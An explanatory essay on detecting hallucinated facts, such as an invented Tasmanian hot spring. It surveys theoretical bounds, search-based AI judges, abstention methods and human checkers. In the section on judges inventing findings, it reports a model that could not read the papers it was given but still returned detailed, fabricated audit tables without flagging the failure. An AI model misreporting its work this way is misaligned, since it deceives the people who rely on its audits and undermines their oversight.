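*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a numerical link between a model's errors in writing and its errors in telling valid statements from false ones. In its Is-It-Valid test, half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take the test if we count it as accepting a statement whenever its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors.

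Let *err* be the probability that the model writes an error, and *err<sub>IIV</sub>* the share of test items it misclassifies. Then

*err ≥ 2 err<sub>IIV</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, which is usually small compared with |*E*|. A birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of valid text that does.

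The proof uses a test in which half the items are valid and half are errors, so twice the misclassification rate is the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The model writes each accepted error with a probability above a threshold of 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the probability that it writes one of them. If the model is well calibrated, the share of valid text below the threshold roughly equals the share of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output is errors, because there are few valid statements and those below the threshold have tiny probabilities. Adding the probabilities of errors above and below the threshold gives the total probability that the model writes an error.

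If a model misclassifies 15% of the items, it should write errors at least about 30% of the time. If it can only guess, it misclassifies about half the items, so almost everything it writes on the subject will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to what they call arbitrary facts, which no one could infer from a pattern. Their example is birthdays, and many park names are similar. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model, which has had no further tuning, should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it covered neither questions nor "I don't know" answers.

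Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model hasn't seen at all. If the training text mentions municipal parks 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of parks that appear only once, a method from Alan Turing estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will be of a park the model hasn't seen. A well-calibrated model will then write about unseen parks roughly 20% of the time, and because it doesn't know their names, it will invent them.

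If we measure the coverage *c* in the recognition formula by mentions of parks, the share of facts seen once approximates 1 − *c*. If we count each park equally, coverage will usually be lower, because the missing parks are mostly ones that people rarely mention. A model may also fail to remember a park it has seen, which lowers coverage further.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model from scratch on 10,000 statements and varied how often the facts were repeated. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

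Miao and Kearns found that the hallucination rate also depended on the type of model and training data, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. They could also reduce hallucination by up to 40%, without changing the share of facts seen once, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This deliberately miscalibrated the models by making them overconfident about some facts. In tests that included larger language models, the method significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight set-ups.

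The inequality means a model that classifies poorly will also write poorly, but the converse doesn't follow. A model that invents parks in 60% of its answers could still be good at identifying invented parks when asked, so the result is compatible with the view that checking is easier than writing.

The test also differs from what a judge does in practice. Its errors are random, while a fabrication in a travel guide is one that a language model gave a high probability, which probably makes it harder to catch. The bound applies to well-calibrated base models, but the models people use as judges have had further training, which can make them less well calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with GPT-4. The bound therefore doesn't give a minimum error rate for such a judge.

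### Abstaining and using evidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain. A judge could likewise answer "cannot tell" about an unfamiliar municipal park.

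Tests often discourage models from admitting that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scored best by always guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

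The judge's best response to an unfamiliar park depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. The judge should call an unfamiliar famous park invented, which would be right 69% of the time, and an unfamiliar municipal park real, which would be right 87% of the time. But it would then accept 98 of the 100 invented municipal parks as real. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the judge should abstain on both kinds of park.

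Abstaining prevents wrong verdicts, but it doesn't find the fabrications. A judge that abstained on every unfamiliar municipal park would leave 728 of the 1,000 names for someone else to check. An abstention is useful if it is accurate, but it is far less than a publisher hoped for.

The other reply is to give the judge evidence. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that in the worst case no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true. This is compatible with the probes' results, because a signal can be right much more often than chance without guaranteeing anything. Karpowicz argues that a checker can instead certify that the evidence supports an answer, provided someone has decided what counts as evidence. But some true statements have no supporting evidence, and evidence can also support false ones.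 For example, if a second travel website had copied the Weldborough entry, a judge that accepted that website as evidence would find the existence of the hot springs fully supported.

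## The view that the judge must look things up

A judge can search for a park it has never encountered, and people who hold the third view think it must do so when it can't tell from memory whether the park exists.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a judge that decides from the material it is given with one that works in steps. The stepwise judge keeps a record of the text and everything it has found, and uses it to choose its next action, such as running a search or opening a page. It adds the result to the record and gives a verdict when it stops. Asking one judge the same question several times and taking a vote doesn't count as working in steps, because it only repeats the overall scoring.

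Working in steps doesn't always help. In a comparison by You and colleagues, five such judges showed uneven gains on benchmarks that mostly test agreement with people's preferences. One would expect this if the benefit comes from finding missing evidence, since web pages can help establish whether a hot spring exists but don't record which of two blog posts a person would prefer.

### From an article to a list of claims

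Suppose a travel article contains this entry, written here in the style of the Tasmanian list:

*Weldborough Hot Springs, in the island's northeast, offers a peaceful escape. Its water is rich in therapeutic minerals.*

A search engine can't do much with the whole entry, so a search judge first splits it into atomic claims:

- There is a place called Weldborough Hot Springs.
- Weldborough Hot Springs is in northeast Tasmania.
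- The water of Weldborough Hot Springs contains therapeutic minerals.

The judge drops "a peaceful escape" because nobody can verify it. It also replaces "the island" with "Tasmania" and "its" with the name of the springs, so that each claim makes sense without the rest of the article.

A judge can make errors when it checks claims out of context. *HalluHard* found this with computer code. A judge that searched the web for a single function could report that it didn't exist, although the program had defined it a few lines earlier. For coding questions, *HalluHard* therefore gave the judge the whole answer. A judge could make the same kind of mistake with a guidebook that makes up its own name for a walk on page 3 and uses it again on page 10.

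Next, the judge writes queries, perhaps "Weldborough Hot Springs" and then "thermal springs northeast Tasmania". The broader query is probably more useful, because a search for an invented name may return little besides the article it came from. In July 2025, the judge would probably have found pages about the village and its hotel, and about the thermal pool at Hastings, but nothing independent about springs at Weldborough. Today it would also find news reports that the springs don't exist.

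The judge then decides whether the pages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. Many systems treat the last two outcomes alike, so a claim fails unless the pages support it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, used a similar rule when they asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other things. Their judge could use anything it knew to reject a statement, but it could credit a fact only after verifying it. They also asked about invented people and artifacts as a control, and the judge credited the models with knowing these at most 2% of the time. The figure was 6% for invented research papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper contains. A strict rule can therefore stop most plausible inventions from passing, but it will also reject true details that the judge cannot confirm.

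The last step is to add up the verdicts. Min and colleagues introduced the standard score, FActScore, in 2023. If *A* is the set of atomic claims in a text *y*, and *s(a)* is 1 when a chosen source of knowledge supports claim *a* and 0 when it doesn't, then

*FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) Σ s(a)*

The score is the share of claims that the source supports. If the article has three supported claims about Hastings and three failed claims about the imaginary springs, it scores 3/6, or 50%. Two more invented details about the springs would lower the score to 3/8, or 38%, although the number of invented places would be the same. A publisher looking for invented places needs the list of failed claims, grouped by place, more than the score.

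### Snippets and whole pages

In 2024, Wei and colleagues built an influential search judge called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). It splits an answer into self-contained claims. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, the model reasons about whether the results support the claim.

SAFE sees only the snippets of text that a search engine shows under each result. *HalluHard* points out that this can lead SAFE to reject true claims and accept false ones. The sentence that supports a true claim may be further down the page, or in a table or footnote, while an ambiguous snippet may seem to support a false claim. For example, a page about a driving route might mention the thermal pool at Hastings and the hotel at Weldborough in one sentence, and a snippet that cut the sentence short could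 seem to put the pool at Weldborough.

The judge they built in early 2026 reads whole documents. It searches for up to five rounds, with five candidate sources in each, and stops early if a language model decides there is enough evidence. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, cuts them into blocks, and keeps the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words. If the judge still can't decide, it passes the claim to another model that can search the web freely.

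The judge reads the cited source as well as confirming that it exists, so it can catch subtler errors. For example, one answer claimed that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited a real paper about it. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time, so the judge marked the claim as a hallucination. Travel guides seldom cite sources, so this judge would need adapting before it could check one.

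To test the judge, the team asked two postgraduate students to check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each judge's labels matched those the students settled on.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
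| *HalluHard*'s judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Reading whole documents seems to help, although the lead over SAFE on content is only about seven claims. All the judges were better at confirming that a source existed than at judging whether it supported a claim. If the same holds for places, a search judge should be better at catching an invented name than a false description of a real river.

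The results for the writing models show a similar difference. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate to about 30% and cut the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54% to 38%. On the research questions, the team also recorded which part of each claim had failed.

| Model | Source doesn't exist or is wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
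| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Searching removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. One cause was that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly in that format. Search did not help on legal questions, where GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a judge also has to find a page and read it correctly.

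The rates also depend heavily on the topic. According to *HalluHard*, OpenAI has reported a hallucination rate of about 1% for GPT-5 models on the LongFact questions, even without web access. Those questions are mostly about subjects that many websites cover, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how often a model invents small parks, or how well a search judge would find them.

### What deeper reading gains

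Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built DeepFact-Eval, a judge that uses search to check research reports written by AI systems. It first reads the whole report to find the context of a claim. It then writes varied queries, retrieves documents and summarises them. Because a summary may omit the detail that matters, it also writes follow-up questions for each document and goes back to look for the answers. It repeats the process until it has enough evidence or has used up its budget.

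They compared it with other checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports in fields outside computer science. All the checkers in the table used the same language model, GPT-4.1. The team turned GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, into a checker. The share of unsupported claims that each checker flagged is approximate because it has to be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

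| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims flagged | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 80% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, in groups of ten claims | 76.3% | 11% | about 57% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 12% | about 76% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE only because it raised fewer false alarms. It did not catch more of the unsupported claims. SAFE flagged well over half of the supported claims, and Huang and colleagues explain that checkers of this kind often label a claim "unsupported" when a search finds nothing useful. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim, including those for which it had found only loosely related material.

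The gap would probably be a different size for travel writing. Wei and colleagues designed SAFE to check simple facts, whereas the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over a long document. On the claims that the *HalluHard* team checked, SAFE was only about six points behind the judge that read full texts. The existence of a hot spring is closer to the simple facts SAFE was designed for, although a small place may be mentioned only deep inside a long page.

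The test may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Specialists labelled the claims, then revised their labels in three rounds after reading the arguments of AI checkers, and in two of those rounds the checker was a version of DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval also did well on outside tests, agreeing with the existing labels 84.6% of the time on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. The team examined the disagreements, attributed many of them to faulty or ambiguous labels, and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%, but the lower figures are safer to rely on.

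Cost limits how widely anyone could use it. At $1.16 a claim, checking one claim about each of 200 places would cost $232. Checking claims in groups of ten would cut that to $42, but in this test the grouped version missed many more unsupported claims.

### How many planted errors a search judge finds

We need a search judge's recall and false positive rate to estimate how it would perform on a guidebook, because agreement with labels doesn't show this directly. Obeso and colleagues measured both for Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that they used with web search to label the training data for their probes.

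Their prompt asks the judge to pick out names, dates, places, quantities and references, and to label each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Each detail must be both real and correct in its sentence, so a real name in the wrong place counts as an error. The prompt also tells the judge to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and not to guess about them.

The researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation, so that the judge couldn't rely on having memorised the wording. They then had a model insert small errors, such as a wrong date or number or a quotation credited to the wrong person, and recorded where each one was. The judge found 729 of the 904 errors planted in the 100 texts, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

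Suppose a guide names 40 places and 4 of them are invented. At these rates, we would expect the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented places (4) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Real places (36) | 5.7 | 30.3 |

The judge flags about nine names, and about three of them are invented, so its precision is near 36%. Someone still has to check all nine, but the judge has narrowed the search, since only 2.5% of the names it did not flag are invented, compared with 10% of all the names in the guide. In the longer guidebook, which has four invented names among 200, it would wrongly flag about 31 real names, and its precision would fall to 9%.

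Catching more inventions would not raise the judge's precision much. With perfect recall, it would catch all 4 inventions in the shorter guide but still raise 5.7 false alarms, so its precision would be 41%. To reach 80% precision at its current recall, it would need to cut its false positive rate from 15.8% to about 2%.

It's hard to know how well these rates apply to invented places. The planted errors were about subjects with Wikipedia articles, so a search could often find the correct date or number. A search for an invented park would usually find nothing that contradicts the text, so the judge would probably answer "Insufficient Information", which the researchers count as a hallucination. Its recall might be higher for invented parks than for wrong dates. But it would flag real parks with no web presence for the same reason, so its false positive rate could rise too.

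The 15.8% may also include some real errors, if the Wikipedia passages contained mistakes or the rewriting added any. Obeso and colleagues say they saw no sign that the rewriting added errors. But in similar work by Lovering and colleagues (2025), reviewers found that a large majority of the flags on items that had not been planted pointed to real mistakes in the source papers.

A human annotator also labelled 50 details independently and agreed with the judge on 42 of them (84%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The comparison also leaves out any errors that the judge had failed to pick out.

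These figures also affect the case for judges that work from memory, because the researchers scored their probes on long texts against the search judge's labels. An AUC of 0.90 therefore measures how well a probe predicts those labels, which are wrong fairly often.

### Searching only when memory is unsure

Searching for every claim is slow, and wasteful for a place as well known as Cradle Mountain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) propose in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that a judge should try its memory first, search if it's unsure, and decline to answer if it's still unsure. They also set a limit on how often the verdicts it does give can be wrong.

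Their judge reads a question and a proposed answer and replies "True" or "False". If *p* is the probability it assigns to "True", its uncertainty is

*U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)*

The uncertainty is highest when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when the judge is nearly certain either way. If it is at or below a threshold *t₁*, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web with the original question, adds the titles and snippets of the top three results to the prompt, and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, *t₂*. If not, it abstains and marks the case for a person to review.

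The system chooses the thresholds using a set of cases with known answers. The user sets a maximum error rate, α. For each pair of thresholds, the system counts how many verdicts it would have accepted and how many of those would have been wrong. Because a small sample can have few errors by luck, it then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, roughly the highest true error rate still plausible given those counts. With 95% confidence, no errors in 59 accepted verdicts gives a bound just under 5%, and 10 errors in 100 gives a bound of about 16%. Among the pairs with a bound no higher than α, the system picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

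For any fixed pair of thresholds, Badshah and colleagues prove that

*Pr(R ≤ R<sub>upper</sub>) ≥ 1 − δ*

Here *R* is the true error rate among accepted verdicts, *R<sub>upper</sub>* is the bound, and δ is the chance of failure the user will tolerate, which is 5% in their main tests. The proof works because the two uncertainty scores and the fixed thresholds completely determine which verdicts the system accepts, so the accepted cases are still independent draws with a single error rate, whether or not the judge searched.

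In practice, though, the system tries many pairs on the same data and keeps the top one, which may look best partly by luck. The proof doesn't cover this step. The team also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs.

They tested four judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. Average error rates stayed at or below the chosen limit in all 32 combinations of judge, writing model and question set. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, when it judged its own answers. The last two columns show the share of verdicts the system accepted with an error limit of 20%.

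| Question set | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Accepted, memory only | Accepted, memory then search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |

Evidence greatly improved the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the small judge, especially on PopQA, where it was right less than half the time from memory. The gains were smaller on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. On that model's PopQA answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. As with the probes, text from a stronger model was harder to check.

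Giving the judge more search results didn't help. With nine results instead of three, the share of verdicts it could give within the 20% limit fell from 48% to 36% for Llama's PopQA answers. Across the tests, searching also left the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. The second threshold is useful in those cases because it stops the judge from treating whatever it found as an answer.

A 20% error limit is loose for a publisher. With a limit of 5%, the system accepted no more than 21% of the verdicts in any combination, and often none. Better judges might do well under a tighter limit, but the team didn't test any.

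The limit also applies to all accepted verdicts together, which is a problem when fabrications are rare. In the guidebook with 200 names and four inventions, a judge could meet a 5% limit by confidently calling every name real, because only 2% of its verdicts would be wrong. A publisher would need a separate limit on the share of invented names that the judge calls real, and a good number of known inventions to calibrate it.

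The calibration cases also have to resemble the ones the judge will see later, which is harder to ensure with web search because the results keep changing. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, many of the top pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits. Changing the writing model or the kind of question would require a new calibration, so thresholds set on trivia wouldn't guarantee those limits for Tasmanian place names.

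The method also depends on the judge being unsure about the right claims. *HalluHard* includes a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but little-known ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that models guess about obscure works because the training data contains a little information about them, whereas it contains nothing about invented ones.

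This gives some support to the view that models can recognise inventions from memory. But the models were answering questions, and a judge that reads a confident description of a place may react differently. If judges behave similarly, they may look up small real places too rarely, because a faint memory makes them overconfident.

### When the judge prefers its own memory

Finding the right page doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate agreed with the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong one. For example, when they changed the reference for a question about goalkeepers from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the judge was supposed to accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

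On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o seems to have done something close to this, because the judges' errors were mostly rejections of candidates that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

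The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the drop. It almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with what a judge already believed. It was larger when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

Lee and colleagues found that changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, although the same request helped when the wrong references were plausible. Larger models weren't consistently better, but models trained to reason did much better. With swapped references, Qwen3-30B scored 49.3% in its ordinary form and 85.2% in its reasoning form.

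In fact-checking, a judge can be right to reject a false reference, such as a web page that places the Eiffel Tower in Beijing. Lee and colleagues tested whether judges follow instructions when grading answers, and did not extend the experiment to checking facts against web pages. Still, it shows that a judge's verdict may not depend on the deciding text even when that text is in its prompt.

This risk is probably minor for a small invented park, because the judge has no strong belief about it. It seems more likely to matter for a well-known place that has changed, such as a renamed park. The judge may find the city's announcement of the new name and still report that no such park exists.

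### When the judge invents its findings

A judge can also invent details. Obeso and colleagues noticed that their search judge occasionally labelled details that weren't in the text. For example, it might object to the amount an investment firm had put into Facebook when the text never mentioned the firm. They discarded every label whose words did not exactly match the text.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) describe a much worse case in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted errors in published papers on supply chains and medicine and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, to find them. Each paper had a misspelled word, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd insertion, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

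| Task | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Batches of three and seven | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Six batches of eight | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the large run, the model failed to read the papers but returned tables of errors in the requested format without flagging the failure. The tables included page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. The model had invented many of the errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". These resembled the absurd phrases that the researchers had planted but appeared in none of the papers.

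Parekh and colleagues attribute this mainly to workload and recommend small batches. Batch size alone is unlikely to explain their figures, because the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and one extra paper per batch should not have reduced that to almost nothing. In every run, the model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve them. They also ran each test only once, with the free version of one model. The experiment therefore can't show how many documents are too many, but it shows that a model can produce a convincing audit of papers it may never have read.

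In the runs that worked, which used single papers and small batches, the model found 9 of the 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of the 12 reversed claims and 6 of the 12 misspellings. An invented hot spring is more like a reversed claim than an absurd insertion such as a dolphin choir, because it reads naturally.

Made-up findings are at least easy to screen for. Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the source text for the exact words of every reported error, which an ordinary program can do with little computation. A publisher could check the evidence the same way, by confirming that each sentence the judge quotes appears on the page it cites. This would have caught the telepathic squirrel, but it would not catch a judge that quotes the guide and the web page accurately and is still wrong about whether the park exists.

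## The view that people must check, and how well people do

A person can check a place in ways that a search judge can't. Someone unsure about Weldborough Hot Springs could phone the hotel or drive to the village. Kristy Probert, who lives and works there, didn't have to look anything up. Supporters of the fourth view think people must do at least the last part of the checking, because there may be nothing online about a small place for a judge to find.

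Researchers often measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels that people wrote, as the *HalluHard* team did with its two students. If people are bad at spotting fabrications, those scores are less reliable than they seem.

Local knowledge also covers only a small area, so the publisher of a guide to 200 places would have to find and call many people. Probert learned of the springs only because tourists began calling her. Experiments on human checkers have mostly tested people at a screen, so they measure how well people read and search, but not what a phone call to Weldborough would add.

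### Casual readers

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles people deliberately wrote about things that don't exist. One described Balboa Creole French, an imaginary language of Balboa Island in California, and reportedly drew people to the island to study it.

The experiment used 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles created on the same days, with similar lengths, links and formatting. These formed 320 pairs, each with one hoax and one genuine article. For each pair, ten paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to pick the hoax from the text alone, without searching the web.

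The readers were right 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A program the researchers had trained to recognise hoaxes scored 86% on the same pairs, but it also used the author's editing history, the number of other Wikipedia articles that mentioned the subject, and the links among related articles. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, such as its length and formatting, it scored 47%, about the same as guessing. The program's advantage therefore came from evidence outside the article. The readers did get some information from the text, since they beat the program when it used only appearance.

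Some of this outside evidence would help with places too. Other articles had often mentioned a real subject before it had its own article, but had mentioned hoax subjects much less. But a travel guide written by a language model has no author's editing history to check. That history was among the most useful clues to a hoax, because hoaxers often opened an account just to post one.

The readers tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer of the two articles. The hardest hoaxes to identify were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. Readers correctly identified "TV5 (Malaysia)" as a hoax in only 33% of verdicts, compared with 96% for "Mama Mo Yeah". In 69% of verdicts, they mistook the article on DXMM, a real radio station in the Philippines, for the hoax, perhaps because it was short and clumsily phrased.

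A guidebook reader's task is harder than the workers' in some respects. The workers knew one of the two articles was a hoax, and the invention filled a whole article instead of one line. Kumar, West and Leskovec excluded false facts in otherwise correct articles because Wikipedia had no way of tagging them. But they chose hoaxes that had already lasted and attracted readers, so a typical invention might be easier to spot.

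Wikipedia's volunteers can search the web and check references, and they usually work quickly. The researchers found 21,218 hoaxes that editors had flagged and deleted. Editors flagged 90% of these within an hour of a volunteer's first check, but about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of surviving at least another year. These figures exclude any hoaxes that nobody has found. When the researchers ran their program on Wikipedia's whole history, it identified an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, that had been on the site for almost seven years.

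### The fortress at Trabzon

Those hoaxes date from before language models could write a convincing article on request. In January 2023, someone created a Wikipedia article about Amberlihisar, an Ottoman fortress in the Turkish city of Trabzon. The article passed the site's review for new articles, and nobody discovered that the fortress was fictional until that December, according to WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who look for AI-written text.

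Wikipedia editors kept a copy of the hoax article as *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar*. In the article, Mehmed the Conqueror builds the fortress in 1466, and it later withstands a Russian siege of about six months. The text gives the size of the garrison, quotes a Russian captain's admiring notes, and lists 22 references, most with page numbers. It mentions that Amberlihisar is less well known than the Topkapi Palace, which gives readers a reason for never having heard of it. TechSpot reports that the article was 2,000 words long and included enough true information to make it credible.

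A reviewer can check references from a desk. The volunteers blame fake citations for letting such hoaxes through, and advise editors to look up every source. A Google search found none of the Russian and Hungarian works cited in an AI-written article on Leninist historiography. A real source can also mislead, as when an article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, cited a genuine French article about crabs.

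The volunteers have also learned to recognise some of language models' catchphrases, as Ilyas Lebleu, a founding member, explained in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. These phrases can help an editor decide which articles to examine, but not which place in an AI-written guide is invented, because the entries for the real places have the same style.

### People who can search

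Searching improves people's judgement when the web contains the answer. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of nine chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Three answers were true, three contained minor hallucinations and three contained major ones. One group saw only the questions and answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

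Both groups with search results rated the hallucinated answers as less accurate than the first group did. People who searched for themselves were no more sceptical of hallucinations than people shown results someone else had chosen, but they rated true answers higher and were more confident. The researchers used general questions whose answers they could confirm from reliable sources, so a search was likely to find something useful. A search for an invented spring might find no evidence for or against its existence, and the experiment doesn't show what people would conclude from that.

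Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, their search judge, with crowd workers, people paid to do small labelling tasks. The Decoder reports that SAFE agreed with existing human labels on 72% of 16,011 facts. In a sample of 100 disputed facts, SAFE was right about 76, the human labellers about 19, and neither about 5. If the sample is typical, the crowd workers mislabelled about 23% of all the facts and SAFE about 7%, not counting facts where both made the same mistake. These accuracy figures depend on the judgment of whoever settled the disputes, whom The Decoder doesn't identify. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowd workers.

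The researchers described SAFE's performance as "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared the label to calling chess software from 1985 superhuman, according to VentureBeat. The objection seems right, because the study didn't compare SAFE with professional fact-checkers, who might do much better.

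Working conditions may explain some of the errors that paid labellers make. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the *Guardian*'s account of a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models for a contractor. Her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. If those words contained 20 details to check, she would have had at most 45 seconds on average to check each one.

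SAFE also makes mistakes that a person would probably question. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that repetitive search snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. People and search judges fail in different ways, so a publisher might do better using both.

### Experts

Huang and colleagues tested better-qualified checkers while building the set of research claims they used to compare DeepFact-Eval with other judges. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed six research questions on topics they had published on, and AI systems wrote reports answering them. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, and the team sampled 40 claims from each report for the students to label.

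A quarter of the items were hidden tests whose answers the team already knew. To make the false items, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, for example by crediting a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The true items were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The students knew there would be hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

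The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false. The students got 87 claims right, so they caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (73%) of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

The students then audited an AI checker's work in three more rounds. They saw its verdict and reasons, and changed a label only if the case for its verdict was stronger than the case for the existing label. The researchers warned them that both the checker's verdicts and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

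| Round | AI checker | Students' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the students alone had 87 claims right and the checker had 104. The checker was right about 40 of the 56 claims that the students had wrong, and they accepted its correction on 32. It was wrong about 23 claims that they had right, and they accepted its wrong answer on 4. After the audit, the students had 115 claims right, more than the checker, so they weren't simply adopting its answers.

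These results support using people to audit AI checkers more than to check claims unaided. But no group in the study took a second look without an AI checker, so some of the improvement may have come from spending extra time on the difficult claims. The auditor also may not need to be a person, since when AI checkers audited one another, the result was always more accurate than the audited checker alone.

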